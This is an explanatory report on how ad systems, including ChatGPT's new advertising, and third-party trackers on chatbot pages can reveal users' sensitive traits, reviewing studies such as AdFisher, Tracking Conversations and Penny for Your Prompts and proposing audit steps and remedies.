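AdFisher's method is worth copying because it doesn't require researchers to guess which ads will differ. It trains software on the ads from 900 browsers to tell the two groups apart, then tests it on the other 100. In this experiment, the software put 81% of those 100 in the right group. To check whether luck could explain that, AdFisher shuffled the browsers between the groups a million times, and almost none of the shuffles scored as well.

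The empty page may have an innocent explanation. The rehab center's own website was among the 100 that the browsers visited, so the center may have been paying to show ads to its own past visitors, a practice called remarketing. In that case, Google might not have inferred an interest, though the user would have seen the same thing on the screen. Google's advertiser policy, *Health in personalized advertising*, now bars advertisers from using their own lists of visitors or customers to promote addiction counseling. They can still use Google's ready-made audiences, from which the company says it excludes sensitive signals.

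The settings page had some effect on ads. When the simulated browsers visited a dating site and then removed the dating interest, dating ads disappeared from the top ads they received. AdFisher found no significant change in ads after visits to websites about infertility or mental disorders, but Datta and colleagues note that this doesn't prove there was no effect.

Interest labels have since become an even less complete record, because platforms increasingly let AI choose the audience. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) reports that 76.4% of the sensitive financial ads it examined did not target any interest. The ads people see can still be revealing. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) describes language models that inferred party preference, job status and education from 435,000 ads shown to 891 Facebook users.

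Controls that rely on labels may also stop working well. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, recruited 201 Facebook users and asked a random half to tell Facebook to show them less about either parenting or weight control. They found no significant reduction in such ads, but only 46 people used the ad control for parenting and 28 for weight control, so the study may have missed an effect. Among the weight control participants, the share of ads related to that topic rose from 2.9% to 16.1% for people who didn't use the ad control and from 3.8% to 11.4% for those who did. The smaller rise could be a modest effect of the ad control or chance.

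Facebook's explanations for individual ads did not help much either. For 67% of ads for local businesses and services, the "Why am I seeing this ad?" page gave only generic reasons, such as being an adult in the United States.

### What ChatGPT's topics page can prove

ChatGPT's ad controls include a page like Google's, which OpenAI calls "History and Topics".

A sensitive topic on this page is strong evidence of a sensitive inference. If a test account asks only for low-potassium recipes and the page later lists "kidney disease", the system has inferred a health condition and stored it. The tester can report this after a single test, although repeating the test would show how often it happens.

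The page can also help to test deletion. OpenAI says that deleting ads data clears the ad history and topics but doesn't affect chats. A tester could delete the data, leave personalization on, and check over the next month whether the same topics return. If they do, the system has probably drawn them again from old chats or memories, and a user who wanted to remove the topic "kidney disease" would have to delete those too.

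An empty or harmless list proves much less, because a past chat or a memory could lead to an ad for kidney patients even if no related topic is listed. The "About this ad" option in ChatGPT might reveal such a case, but its explanations could be as generic as Facebook's. Testers should save the ads along with the topics, as AdFisher did.

Counting the people who have a sensitive label is also harder in ChatGPT. Researchers could do this on Facebook because its advertising tool reported the size of each label's audience. OpenAI's help page describes nothing similar, so an auditor would need volunteers to share their topics pages. OpenAI could make this easier by publishing its full list of topics, as Google did, and the number of people who have each one.

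### A procedure for auditing labels

Official audits have not always looked far beyond the menu that advertisers see. The EU bans targeted ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how auditors checked compliance. YouTube's auditors accepted that advertisers had no sensitive options to select, and Meta's noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. Neither check would have caught "Sugar substitute". An outside auditor could do better with five steps:

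1. **Collect the labels.** Create pairs of test accounts whose chats differ in one sensitive fact, and turn on ad personalization. Save each account's topics page and ads every day for several weeks. Ask volunteers for copies of their own pages as well, since real people will have labels that the scripts never produce.
2. **Have people rate them.** Show each label to at least five people who don't know which accounts it came from, and ask whether it is sensitive. Publish the votes as well as the majority's verdict.
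3. **Compare the labels with the known facts.** For each label, count how many accounts have it with the sensitive fact and without it, and calculate the likelihood ratio.
4. **Look for proxies.** Search one half of the accounts for harmless labels, and pairs of labels, that are more common among accounts with the sensitive fact. Then check them on the other half. If a platform has 300 labels that predict nothing, about 15 will still look predictive at the usual 5% level.
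5. **Remove the labels.** Delete the topics and see whether the ads change. If the ads stay the same, the labels probably weren't the cause.

Suppose an auditor runs 200 accounts that chat like kidney patients and 200 that don't, and that 2% of real users have kidney disease.

| Label | Raters who call it sensitive | Kidney accounts with it | Other accounts with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a user with it has kidney disease |
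|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 5 of 5 | 3 | 0 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Low-sodium food | 1 of 5 | 50 | 4 | 12.5 | 20% |
| Home cooking | 0 of 5 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 4% |

The "Kidney disease" category appeared too rarely for the test to show whether it predicts anything. The auditor should still report it, because the platform has stored a medical condition as an advertising label. The platform should delete the label and stop creating it.

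Most raters see nothing wrong with "Low-sodium food", but a user assigned this category is ten times as likely as average to have kidney disease. Deleting it would also affect people who just like less salt, so the platform could merge it into a broader label. If 130 kidney accounts and 62 others had either "Low-sodium food" or "Home cooking", a label combining the two would have a ratio of 2.1, and the chance that a user with that label has kidney disease would fall to about 4%.

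Scripted accounts only simulate real patients, so the auditor should also check the labels assigned to volunteers who have the disease. This would require many volunteers, because if only one patient in 20 had a given label, a group of 20 would include nobody with it about a third of the time.

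## Testing what advertisers and onlookers learn from an ad

An advertiser can learn from a platform's labels without seeing them. If an ad goes only to people the platform has labeled as having kidney disease, anyone who clicks it reveals to the advertiser that they probably have the disease, even if the ad is for soup. This happens only if the platform targets the ad narrowly and the advertiser knows which group it targeted.

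### The nursing degree

The 2010 paper *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems*, by Guha, Cheng and Francis, compared the ads Facebook showed to accounts that differed in sexual orientation. According to the website Autostraddle, the researchers created accounts for one gay man, one lesbian, two straight men and two straight women, with otherwise identical profiles. Ads vary even between identical profiles, so comparing the two straight accounts of each sex gave an idea of how much difference to expect by chance.

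The Advocate (2010) reported that sixty-six ads went only to the gay man, and that half of them never used the word "gay". One was for a nursing degree at a medical college in Florida. Unlike someone clicking an ad for a gay bar, a man who clicked the nursing ad would not have known that he was revealing his orientation to the advertiser, along with an identifier such as a cookie or an IP address. The researchers' institute, MPI-SWS, pointed out that this could happen even if he had hidden his orientation with Facebook's privacy settings.

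The experiment showed who received the ads but not which audiences the advertisers had requested. If Facebook's software had steered the nursing ad toward gay men by itself, the college wouldn't have known that a click suggested the person was gay. This matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI's software does much of the ad targeting.

One remedy discussed at the time was to tell users why they were seeing an ad. MediaPost's *Facebook's Data-Leak Woes Worsening* (2010) considered this more realistic than trusting marketers not to use data they had already collected.

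### Learning from views alone

In July 2010, the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova warned Facebook that an ad can reveal a fact about someone who never clicks it. Suppose an advertiser knows someone's age, town and employer, and that person is the only Facebook user who fits all three. The advertiser adds a private trait to the criteria, runs the ad and checks the report. If the ad got any views, the person's profile probably has the trait. If it got none, that suggests the profile doesn't, provided that the same ad without the private trait did reach the person.

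Facebook changed its ad system a week after hearing from her. The change made these attacks much harder in practice, though they remained possible in principle. Eleven years later, the researchers who targeted members of their own team with Facebook ads still reached specific individuals.

An advertiser on ChatGPT can't pick users by employer from a menu, but a context hint is free text, so it could describe one person. An auditor can test this by using its own account to tell ChatGPT a few invented facts, such as that the user teaches at a certain village school and keeps bees, and one invented sensitive fact. The auditor then buys two ads, one with a hint that fits the ordinary facts and one with a hint that adds the sensitive fact. If both ads appear in the account and the reports count each view, a stranger could have confirmed the sensitive fact. OpenAI updates its counts of views and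 clicks about every 15 minutes, so a single view would also show roughly when the person was chatting.

### What an advertiser on ChatGPT holds after a click

OpenAI promises that advertisers receive only the total numbers of views and clicks. But a click opens the advertiser's own website, where the advertiser can combine the visit with what it already knows about the visitor.

Suppose a bakery that delivers bread runs the ad "Fresh bread, every Friday" in three ad groups, which are sets of ads, each with its own context hints and maximum bid. The hints are "people who bake at home", "people planning a family breakfast" and "people who have just learned that they can't eat gluten". The ad's wording is the same in all three groups, so a user can't tell the versions apart.

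OpenAI lets advertisers add static tracking parameters, or tags, to their links. Everyone who clicks the same ad arrives with the same tag, so the tag can't identify the visitor. But if the bakery gives each ad group its own tag, it can tell which hint led to the click. Someone who arrives with the third tag may well have celiac disease, an immune disorder in which gluten damages the gut.

The bakery's site also receives what any website receives, including the visitor's IP address, type of device and any cookie from an earlier visit. A returning customer may be logged in under her own name. OpenAI doesn't give advertisers names or IP addresses, but the bakery can get them from the visitor's browser and its own records.

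OpenAI's ad-review software also visits landing pages with the tags attached, so an auditor who runs a test ad should remove those visits before counting.

### How much one click tells

Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's users have celiac disease. In a group of a million users, that is 10,000 people. A quarter of them see the bakery's third ad and 4% of those click, which makes 100 clicks. The ad also reaches 1% of the other 990,000 users, and 2% of those click, which makes 198. So 100 of the 298 visitors, or about 34%, have the disease.

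People with celiac disease are 25 times as likely as others to see the ad and, once they see it, twice as likely to click. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50, and Bayes' rule turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 50 to 99. So without asking visitors anything, the bakery can infer that about one in three of those who click has celiac disease.

Imprecise ad matching lowers these figures. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described how ChatGPT sometimes shows ads in unrelated conversations, and about 14% of ads in SE Ranking's test were off topic. The table shows how the bakery's guess would change if some extra views went to random users, or if the system interpreted the hint more loosely.

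| How the ad reaches people | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a visitor has celiac disease |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 50 | 34% |
| 14% of all views go to random users | 42 | 30% |
| Half of all views go to random users | 23 | 19% |
| The ad reaches 5% of people without the disease instead of 1% | 10 | 9% |

Occasional targeting mistakes do little to protect people's privacy. Loose matching protects it much more, because advertisers can't easily tell the clicks of people who are ill from those of home bakers. But advertisers pay for the home bakers' clicks too, which gives OpenAI a strong incentive to match ads more precisely, so people can't rely on bad targeting to protect their privacy.

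### Queries that advertisers can't see

The bakery doesn't know any of these percentages. OpenAI's system writes the queries that match ads to conversations, and advertisers can't see them. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reported on 26 November that the company also has no plans for reports showing which prompts led to an ad.

Advertisers want such reports. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* quotes an ad buyer, Zéa Hirsh, who complained that "we can't see exactly what users are asking when our ads are served". Her complaint is fair from a buyer's side, since she is paying for placements she can't check.

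OpenAI's refusal protects users a great deal. If a report told the bakery that one click on Tuesday morning came from a question about bread after a celiac diagnosis, the bakery could look up the only tagged visit that morning. Its 34% guess would become near certainty, and it might also learn the visitor's name. OpenAI describes the change as "not planned", which doesn't rule it out, and its customers are asking for it, so an auditor should check from time to time whether the reports have become more detailed.

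Advertisers can learn how well a hint works even if they can't see the queries. If 40% of visitors from the third ad group order gluten-free bread, compared with 3% from the other groups, the bakery has measured the difference from its own sales.

The secrecy also means that nobody outside OpenAI, including users and auditors, can see whether a query for the bakery's ad contained "bread delivery" or "celiac". OpenAI could show each user the queries it wrote from her chats without revealing anything to the bakery.

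### Estimating the ratio from outside

An auditor can estimate part of the ratio by acting as the advertiser. The auditor buys an ad for a harmless page without trackers, gives the ad a context hint about avoiding gluten, and runs scripted test accounts. Some accounts chat like people with celiac disease and the rest talk about other things.

Suppose the ad reaches 50 of 200 celiac accounts and 2 of 200 comparison accounts. The observed ratio of the two rates is 25, but 2 in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 200, and the bakery's posterior anywhere from about 7% to 67%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the comparison group, so adding accounts there would narrow these ranges most. If the ad reached 20 of 2,000 comparison accounts, the ratio would lie between about 16 and 41, and the posterior between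 14% and 29%.

The auditor should also run the same ad without the advertiser's hint. If it reaches nearly as many celiac accounts, the hint adds little, and OpenAI's system is finding these people from the ad's text or landing page. Rejecting sensitive hints would then do little to fix the leak.

Scripted accounts can't show how much more likely people with a disease are to click on an ad, because the auditor decides when they click. The auditor could assume that people with and without the disease click equally often, which would probably underestimate how much an advertiser learns from a click, or ask volunteers from both groups which ads they would open.

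### Many ads, one person

A single click is weak evidence, but an advertiser that recognizes returning visitors can combine several. Li (2026), in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, simulated an advertiser on a social network where likes and comments show who reacted to an ad. Each run had 8,000 invented users, some with a hidden interest in health. The advertiser guessed which users had this interest from their reactions and the targeting criteria it had set for each campaign.

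Li scored the guesses by AUC, the chance that the advertiser ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is pure guessing. Over 160 campaigns, the advertiser's score rose from 0.53 to 0.64, and the advertiser became at least 70% confident about 17% of the users. That is a modest result for so many campaigns, but the average user had reacted visibly only about once. When the advertiser targeted ads by three criteria instead of one, it did no better than chance because so few people saw and reacted to them.

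Li then changed what the platform revealed:

| What the advertiser sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everyone who reacted | 0.64 |
| Everyone who reacted, if enough people did | 0.64 |
| A random share of the people who reacted | 0.59 |
| Only certain types of reaction | 0.58 |
| Totals only | 0.50 |

Requiring a minimum number of reactions made no difference, apparently because most campaigns reached it anyway. Reporting only totals removed the leak completely, but the test's design nearly guaranteed this result, since the simulated attack needed to know who reacted. Li treats attacks on totals as a separate problem.

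OpenAI also reports totals, as in the table's last row, but each click takes a visitor to the advertiser's own site, where OpenAI's reporting rules don't apply. For visitors whom the site can recognize, a ChatGPT ad is closer to the first row.

### Customer lists

An advertiser can also start with people it already knows. The technology news site 404 Media tried out ChatGPT's ad system in October 2026. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) describes two ads warning readers that ChatGPT isn't private and that OpenAI hires people to read chats. OpenAI ran both ads. The context hint covered people interested in privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT chats, or current technology and AI. With a hint that broad, an advertiser learns little about a person from a click.

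Cox found that an advertiser can also build an "audience" by uploading email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising identifiers of Android phones. OpenAI checks which ones belong to ChatGPT users. The advertiser can upload the details as they are or hash them first, scrambling them in a way that still allows a match. Meta hashes raw details when an advertiser uploads them. When Cox asked whether OpenAI does the same, the company didn't answer directly.

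OpenAI said that it deletes the uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list doesn't by itself cause an ad to appear. A list needs at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target the people on it or bid more for them. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people. 404 Media didn't test a list, since Cox says in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* that he made his ad without using anyone's personal data. The evidence about lists therefore comes from OpenAI's tools and statements, not from measurements of how lists work in practice.

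A customer list makes a click more revealing because the advertiser may already have the person's name. Suppose the bakery uploads a list of 40,000 past customers, all of whom match chatbot users, and adds the hint about gluten. If 1% of them chat about avoiding gluten that month, the ad can reach 400 people. It might appear to 100 of them and get four clicks. If two of the four are still logged in to the bakery's site, the bakery has learned something about the health of two customers it can name.

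OpenAI can also learn from the list itself. If a fertility clinic uploaded its patients' email addresses, OpenAI could tell which of its users were patients there. Deleting the file would help, but OpenAI would still need some record of which accounts matched for as long as the audience existed. A clinic can avoid this by not uploading patients' addresses, and OpenAI could forbid health advertisers from uploading them.

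### What a minimum size can and can't do

A minimum audience size stops an advertiser from uploading one person's phone number, such as an ex-husband's, to target him with ads. It also means that the totals for an audience usually describe a large group. The 25,000 minimum is high compared with Facebook's 2021 threshold of 1,000, below which it only hid the audience's size.

Minimum audience sizes have failed before, though. Li builds on work by Venkatadri and colleagues, who audited Facebook's customer-list targeting in 2018 and showed that an advertiser could learn private information from the way Facebook assembled audiences and estimated their size. An advertiser can get around a minimum by comparing two large audiences. Suppose a tool rounds sizes down to the nearest hundred, and an advertiser's list of emails contains 60,099 people. The advertiser adds one phone number. If the number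 belongs to somebody new, the tool now shows 60,100. If it belongs to someone whose email is already on the list, the tool still shows 60,000. The advertiser learns whether the phone number belongs to someone on the email list, even though both audiences are more than twice the minimum of 25,000.

An auditor should therefore find out whether OpenAI shows advertisers the size of an audience, how it rounds that number, and whether adding a single test account ever changes what they see. A list that becomes usable at exactly 25,000 matches could also leak information, because one more match could make it usable.

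The auditor should also test exclusion lists. If the minimum size applies only to the list of people an advertiser wants to reach, the advertiser could use a second list to exclude all but a handful of them. The auditor can try this with its own accounts and volunteers and see whether OpenAI still delivers the ad.

In the bakery example, the list held 40,000 people and broke no rule, but only 100 of them saw the ad. A minimum on the number of people who see an ad, after lists, places and context hints have all narrowed the audience, would protect them better.

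### What onlookers can infer from a stream of ads

Browser extensions such as ad blockers and coupon finders often have permission to read the pages a person visits, so they can see all of the person's ads, while a colleague at the next desk sees only one. *When Ads Become Profiles* measures what such an extension could infer from the ads alone.

The ads came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers installed a plugin that recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each ad. It then guessed six traits of the volunteer from the ads in each session, with a new session starting after a gap of more than 389 seconds between ads. Finally, it made an overall guess for each person based on its notes from all their sessions. The volunteers had also filled in a questionnaire about themselves, so the researchers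 could check the guesses.

The researchers compared these guesses with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in Australia as a whole. For some traits this baseline is too easy to beat, because the volunteers weren't typical Australians. The most common party preference nationally was the Liberal and National parties, but only 3% of the volunteers supported them, so the baseline scored 3% on that trait. Always guessing Labor, the most common answer among the volunteers, would have scored 37%. The last column below uses the volunteers' most common answer as the baseline for every trait.

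| Trait | Model's accuracy | Most common answer in Australia | Most common answer among the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 36% | 64% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Education | 44% | 22% | 42% |
| Party preference | 42% | 3% | 37% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 9% | 16% |

The ads revealed a lot about age, and the model's average error was less than one bracket. They also revealed gender fairly well. The model only just beat the stricter baseline on politics and education, and did worse than it on income. Accuracy slightly understates how well the model predicted party preference, because always guessing Labor never identifies a Greens voter. The model's F1 score, averaged over the five possible answers about party, was 0.26, compared with 0.11 for always guessing Labor. Still, the paper's claim that language models can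 "accurately reconstruct" party preference seems too strong to me.

The paper also argues that an onlooker doesn't need to watch for long. From single sessions, the model got gender right 59% of the time. Since 64% of the volunteers who gave their gender as male or female were men, that may be no better than always guessing "man". Newer models did better on a sample of 100 sessions, where GPT-5 got gender right 76% of the time and six human judges averaged 74%. On employment, the best model scored 53% and the humans 38%. Differences of a few points mean little with only 100 sessions, and the humans saw the ads while the models read descriptions of them. The difference in cost is more convincing, because the models cost less than a two-hundredth as much as the human judges. Someone could therefore use them to profile thousands of people when human judges would be too expensive.

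"Betrayed by Your Ads," a 2012 paper, showed that someone who sees a person's targeted ads can work out that person's interests.

The ads matter most where they appear without the conversation, as on Meta's apps. ChatGPT's settings include an ad history that lists ads without the chats, and a partner who picks up an unlocked phone could scroll through it. An auditor can delete a test chat about a sensitive subject and check whether its ad stays in the history. If it does, users may wrongly believe that deleting a chat removes every trace of it.

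The wording around an ad can also reveal something about the user. EconoTimes reports that a separate model writes a neutral introduction for each ad in ChatGPT. To test how neutral these introductions are, the auditor could crop them and their ads out of screenshots, mix in others from ordinary chats, and ask people to guess what each user had been talking about. If people can identify the users with celiac disease more often than chance, a colleague who sees the ad on a user's screen can too.

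### What the remedies cost

Most of these leaks have a remedy, but each remedy takes something from advertisers or users.

| Change | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject hints that describe a sensitive trait | What a click reveals | Sellers of gluten-free bread lose a way to reach people who want it |
| Allow one tag and one landing page per campaign | What a click reveals | Advertisers can't tell which hints work |
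| Send some ads to random users | What a click reveals | In the bakery example, half of all views would have to be random to lower the posterior from 34% to 19% |
| Require a minimum number of actual viewers | What views and lists reveal | Small local businesses may never reach it |
| Keep prompts out of reports | What a click reveals | Advertisers can't check their placements |
| Delete an ad from the history along with its chat | What onlookers see | Users lose a record of why they saw something |

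Rejecting sensitive hints seems to offer the best trade-off, since the bakery could still write "people looking for gluten-free bread", which also describes home cooks and people on fashionable diets. It won't catch every proxy, though. Allowing only one tag would also help if combined with the limit on landing pages. Without that limit, the bakery could send each ad group to a different page and learn the same thing.

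The remedy from 2010, telling users why they were chosen, can protect them from advertisers but expose them to onlookers. If the bakery's ad said "for people who have just learned that they can't eat gluten", the user would know what a click reveals, but so would anyone looking at her screen. OpenAI could instead show the advertiser's hint after she taps the ad and before the bakery's page opens, with a button to go back. Some people would go back, and the bakery would lose those visits.

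## Checking which outside companies receive data from the chat page

Other companies could learn what people discuss with ChatGPT even if OpenAI kept its promises about advertisers. Like most websites, chatbots load code from outside companies to count visits, find errors, run customer support or measure the chatbot's own marketing. These trackers can read parts of the page and send them to the companies that wrote the code, even if the chatbot shows no ads.

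### What trackers can read

If a kidney patient asks for low-potassium dinners, the chatbot might save the conversation as "Meals for kidney disease". That name often becomes the page title, which browsers show on the tab. Many trackers report page titles by default, because shops can use titles such as "Men's running shoes" to see which products interest their visitors. On a chat page, the same default sends the subject of the conversation to the company that runs the tracker.

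Chatbots write these titles automatically, and the titles can name a sensitive topic directly. In tests by IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, Grok saved a question about the first signs of Parkinson's as "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026). A title could also name a condition that the user only implied. Testers should look for such titles, because they contain the chatbot's inference as text that trackers can copy.

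Each chat usually has its own web address. An address made of random characters doesn't reveal the chat's subject, but it lets a tracker recognize the same chat later. If the chatbot lets anyone with the address open the chat, the tracker's owner could read all of it.

Session recording tools, such as Microsoft Clarity, capture the most data. They copy what appears on a page and what the visitor does there, so that the site's owner can replay the visit like a video and spot confusing buttons. On a chat page, the copy includes the conversation unless the owner masks it.

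### One question about pregnancy, asked of 20 chatbots

In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues tested 20 popular chatbots in April 2026. They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" in the Chrome browser and recorded everything the browser sent until the answer was complete. They then searched the recordings for chat content, such as the question and the chat's title and web address, and for details that identify the user, such as a name or email address.

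Websites often compress or encode the data they send, so searching only for plain text would have missed a lot. The researchers decompressed the data, reversed common encodings, and also searched for each item in the scrambled forms that standard hash functions produce. They then looked up who owned each receiving domain and excluded those owned by the chatbot's company.

Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared data with at least one third party, and the recipients belonged to 47 owners. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. The lack of third-party sharing by Gemini and Meta AI is little evidence about advertising, since Google and Meta run their own ad businesses and don't need an outside company's tracker.

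Fifteen chatbots sent out the chat's address or identifier. One of them appears to be Gemini, which sent it to Google's own analytics service, so the number that sent it to another company may be fourteen. The image and role-play service SeaArt sent identifiers to 12 destinations, including Facebook, TikTok and the Russian company Yandex.

Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent plain conversation text to Microsoft Clarity. Microsoft received the exact question, readable parts of the answers, and the account's name and email address, because the chat page displayed them. All three privacy policies named some outside recipients but not Clarity. Genspark also put the whole question into a request to Google Maps, which Google could link to a user signed in to a Google account.

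On Claude and Mistral's Le Chat, a customer support widget from Intercom also sent that company the user's name and email address when the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the widget. Claude has no ads, so this sharing can happen without an ad business.

### Private modes

Many chatbots offer a private or temporary mode that doesn't save the chat. Jazlan and colleagues found no content or identity reaching third parties in any private session. They counted 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside domain in normal sessions and 13 in private ones.

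Those two counts cover different sets of chatbots. All 20 had a normal session, but only seven offered a private mode, according to the paper (ten, according to Jazlan and colleagues' project page). There were about nine outside domains per chatbot in normal sessions and two in private ones. The private recordings also began only when the user switched modes, so they would have missed any name a support widget sent while the ordinary page was loading. Private modes probably help a lot, but the test can't show that a private visit shares nothing about the user.

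The researchers acknowledge that they used only one prompt and tested only the chatbots' websites in Chrome, which blocks fewer trackers than Safari or Firefox. They also note that they didn't test what happens when users refuse cookies.

### What a second chat reveals

Using a single prompt matters because many chatbots write the title only after the first answer. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbots in May with two prompts each and moved between the two chats. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. These included chatbots for health and legal questions, some of which passed on prompts about anxiety and immigration status.

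The researchers then examined nine general-purpose chatbots with a version of Chrome's underlying software that logs every action by a page's code. Six leaked a title or prompt when the user sent a question. All nine did when the user opened an older chat, because the trackers counted this as a visit to a new page and reported its title. One of them, the writing tool Writesonic, also sent out a chat's title when the user deleted the chat. The search assistant You.com put the prompt in the page's address, where any tracker that reads addresses could pick it up.

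On 15 of the 21 chatbots, a single company received both the title and the user's email address. In some cases both arrived in the same request, or in requests that shared an identifier. In others, the company would have had to connect them through clues such as the IP address.

### What refusing cookies changes

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) covers nine large chatbots on the web and eight of their Android apps. It is part of the IMDEA study, whose first results, on four chatbots, appeared in May. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies. According to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026), the researchers asked about health conditions, ignored, rejected or accepted cookies, and used guest, free and paid accounts.

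After users rejected optional cookies, 80.8% of the outside services were still active. That figure counts services and doesn't say what each one received, so the results for individual chatbots are more useful:

- **Grok:** Refusing stopped the trackers from receiving the user's own chats. Users who accepted cookies sent the address and title of a single chat to seven trackers.
- **Claude:** Refusing stopped the forwarding of user activity to 11 advertising platforms. Intercom still received the chat's address and the user's email, because Anthropic classes its cookies as necessary.
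- **Perplexity:** The monitoring company Datadog received chat addresses and email addresses either way.

*KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that trackers on four of the nine chatbots kept collecting data after users refused cookies, and that there was no clear difference between free and paid accounts. When someone opened a shared Grok chat and accepted cookies, TikTok received a picture of part of the conversation, even if the person who wrote the chat had refused them. In one example, the picture showed a question about a biopsy result.

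### Why the three studies differ

| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 20 | 42 | 9, plus 8 Android apps |
| Time and place | April 2026, place not given | May 2026, eastern United States | May 2026, Spain |
| Actions | One question | Two questions, moving between chats | Health questions, some chats shared |
| Cookies | Choice not tested | Accepted | Ignored, rejected or accepted |
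| Google's trackers on Gemini | Not counted as third-party | Not counted as third-party | Counted as third-party |

The last row explains why Oliveira and colleagues found an advertising or tracking company on every chatbot, while Jazlan and colleagues found three chatbots with no third parties. Neither rule is wrong. The narrower one suits someone worried about outside companies, but someone worried about advertising profiles would count Google's ad business wherever it appears.

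The studies also disagree about particular chatbots. Jazlan and colleagues saw Claude's page title, which included a word from the prompt, go to Intercom. According to MacSouverain, the IMDEA researchers saw the address and email go there but not the title. Claude may have changed between the two tests, or the timing of the title may have differed, but there were too few runs per chatbot to tell.

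The blogger ndurner argues in *LeakyLM* that IMDEA's first report was more dramatic than its evidence justified. For ChatGPT and Claude, the report showed that titles, addresses and identifiers left the page, but not that outsiders read chats. The criticism is fair, and the report itself said it had no evidence of trackers reading conversations. But a company that receives the title "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms" along with an identifier has learned something sensitive, even if it never reads the chat.

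### Why a hashed email still identifies a person

Companies often say that they share only a hashed email address. Nobody can directly unscramble a hash, but the same address always produces the same string of letters and digits. Jazlan and colleagues found that SeaArt sent TikTok a hashed email. TikTok can hash its own users' email addresses and look for a match, which would identify the user almost as surely as the plain address.

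A single graphics card can calculate billions of common hashes a second, so a company with a list of 3 billion addresses could hash them all in seconds. Phone numbers are even easier to recover, because a recipient doesn't need a list and can simply hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers.

Hashing protects an email address from a recipient who doesn't know it and can't guess it. A chatbot company could protect addresses from other recipients too by mixing a secret key into each one before hashing it. An analytics firm could then recognize a returning visitor, but TikTok couldn't match the hash to an account. That would defeat the purpose of sending the hash to an advertising company, so a promise to hash email addresses before sharing them for ads offers users little privacy.

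### OpenAI's own marketing

OpenAI also buys ads on other companies' sites. In an email to users dated 30 April 2026, OpenAI said it now shares limited data with advertising partners to promote its products on services such as Instagram. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that *WIRED* found the setting already switched on for two free accounts, but not for paying users. Two accounts are too few to establish how widely the default applied, though the email suggests it was deliberate.

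OpenAI's help page *How We Promote OpenAI on Third-Party Properties* says the partners can receive a cookie identifier, an IP address, and a hashed email address or phone number. Advertisers upload the same kind of identifiers to ChatGPT as customer lists. The partners can also learn whether someone signed up for the free plan or visited a page about a certain OpenAI product. Most of this isn't sensitive, but a visit to a page about ChatGPT's health features might be. A tester could check whether such a visit triggers a request to a partner.

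Users can switch the sharing off under "Marketing Privacy" in their data controls. If they aren't logged in, the choice applies only to the browser they are using.

OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations with these partners. But in their May test in the United States, Bekos and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent conversation titles to Meta and the user's email address, in plain or hashed form, to Google. Sending titles is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement unless a title doesn't count as part of a conversation. In Spain that month, the IMDEA researchers saw ChatGPT send a chat identifier to Datadog but no titles to ad companies. OpenAI says its marketing practices apply only in certain markets, which may explain the difference.

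ChatGPT has since removed the trackers that received titles, as has Grok, and Bekos and colleagues confirmed this before they submitted their paper. OpenAI also updated its privacy policy on 15 August to mention third-party trackers. (It has code on advertisers' own websites as well, and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) reports that its cookie seems designed to link visits there to ChatGPT accounts.)

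### Tools that receive part of the conversation

Assistants can also send data to outside companies even when the chat page has no tracker. Many call outside tools, such as a shop's product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The assistant writes a query based on the conversation, and the tool's operator receives that query.

Some of these tools return ads. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, contacted 101,363 open MCP servers in November and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. They then sent test queries to 171 tools that return ads and accept free text. Repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by 0.42 when the topic changed, and by 0.40 when only the purpose changed, for example to buying something. So the words of the query affect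 the ads on many of these tools, although the topic made no difference on 45% of them.

About 65% of the ad links hid their destination, mostly behind an address on the operator's own site. An operator could therefore record the click as well as the query.

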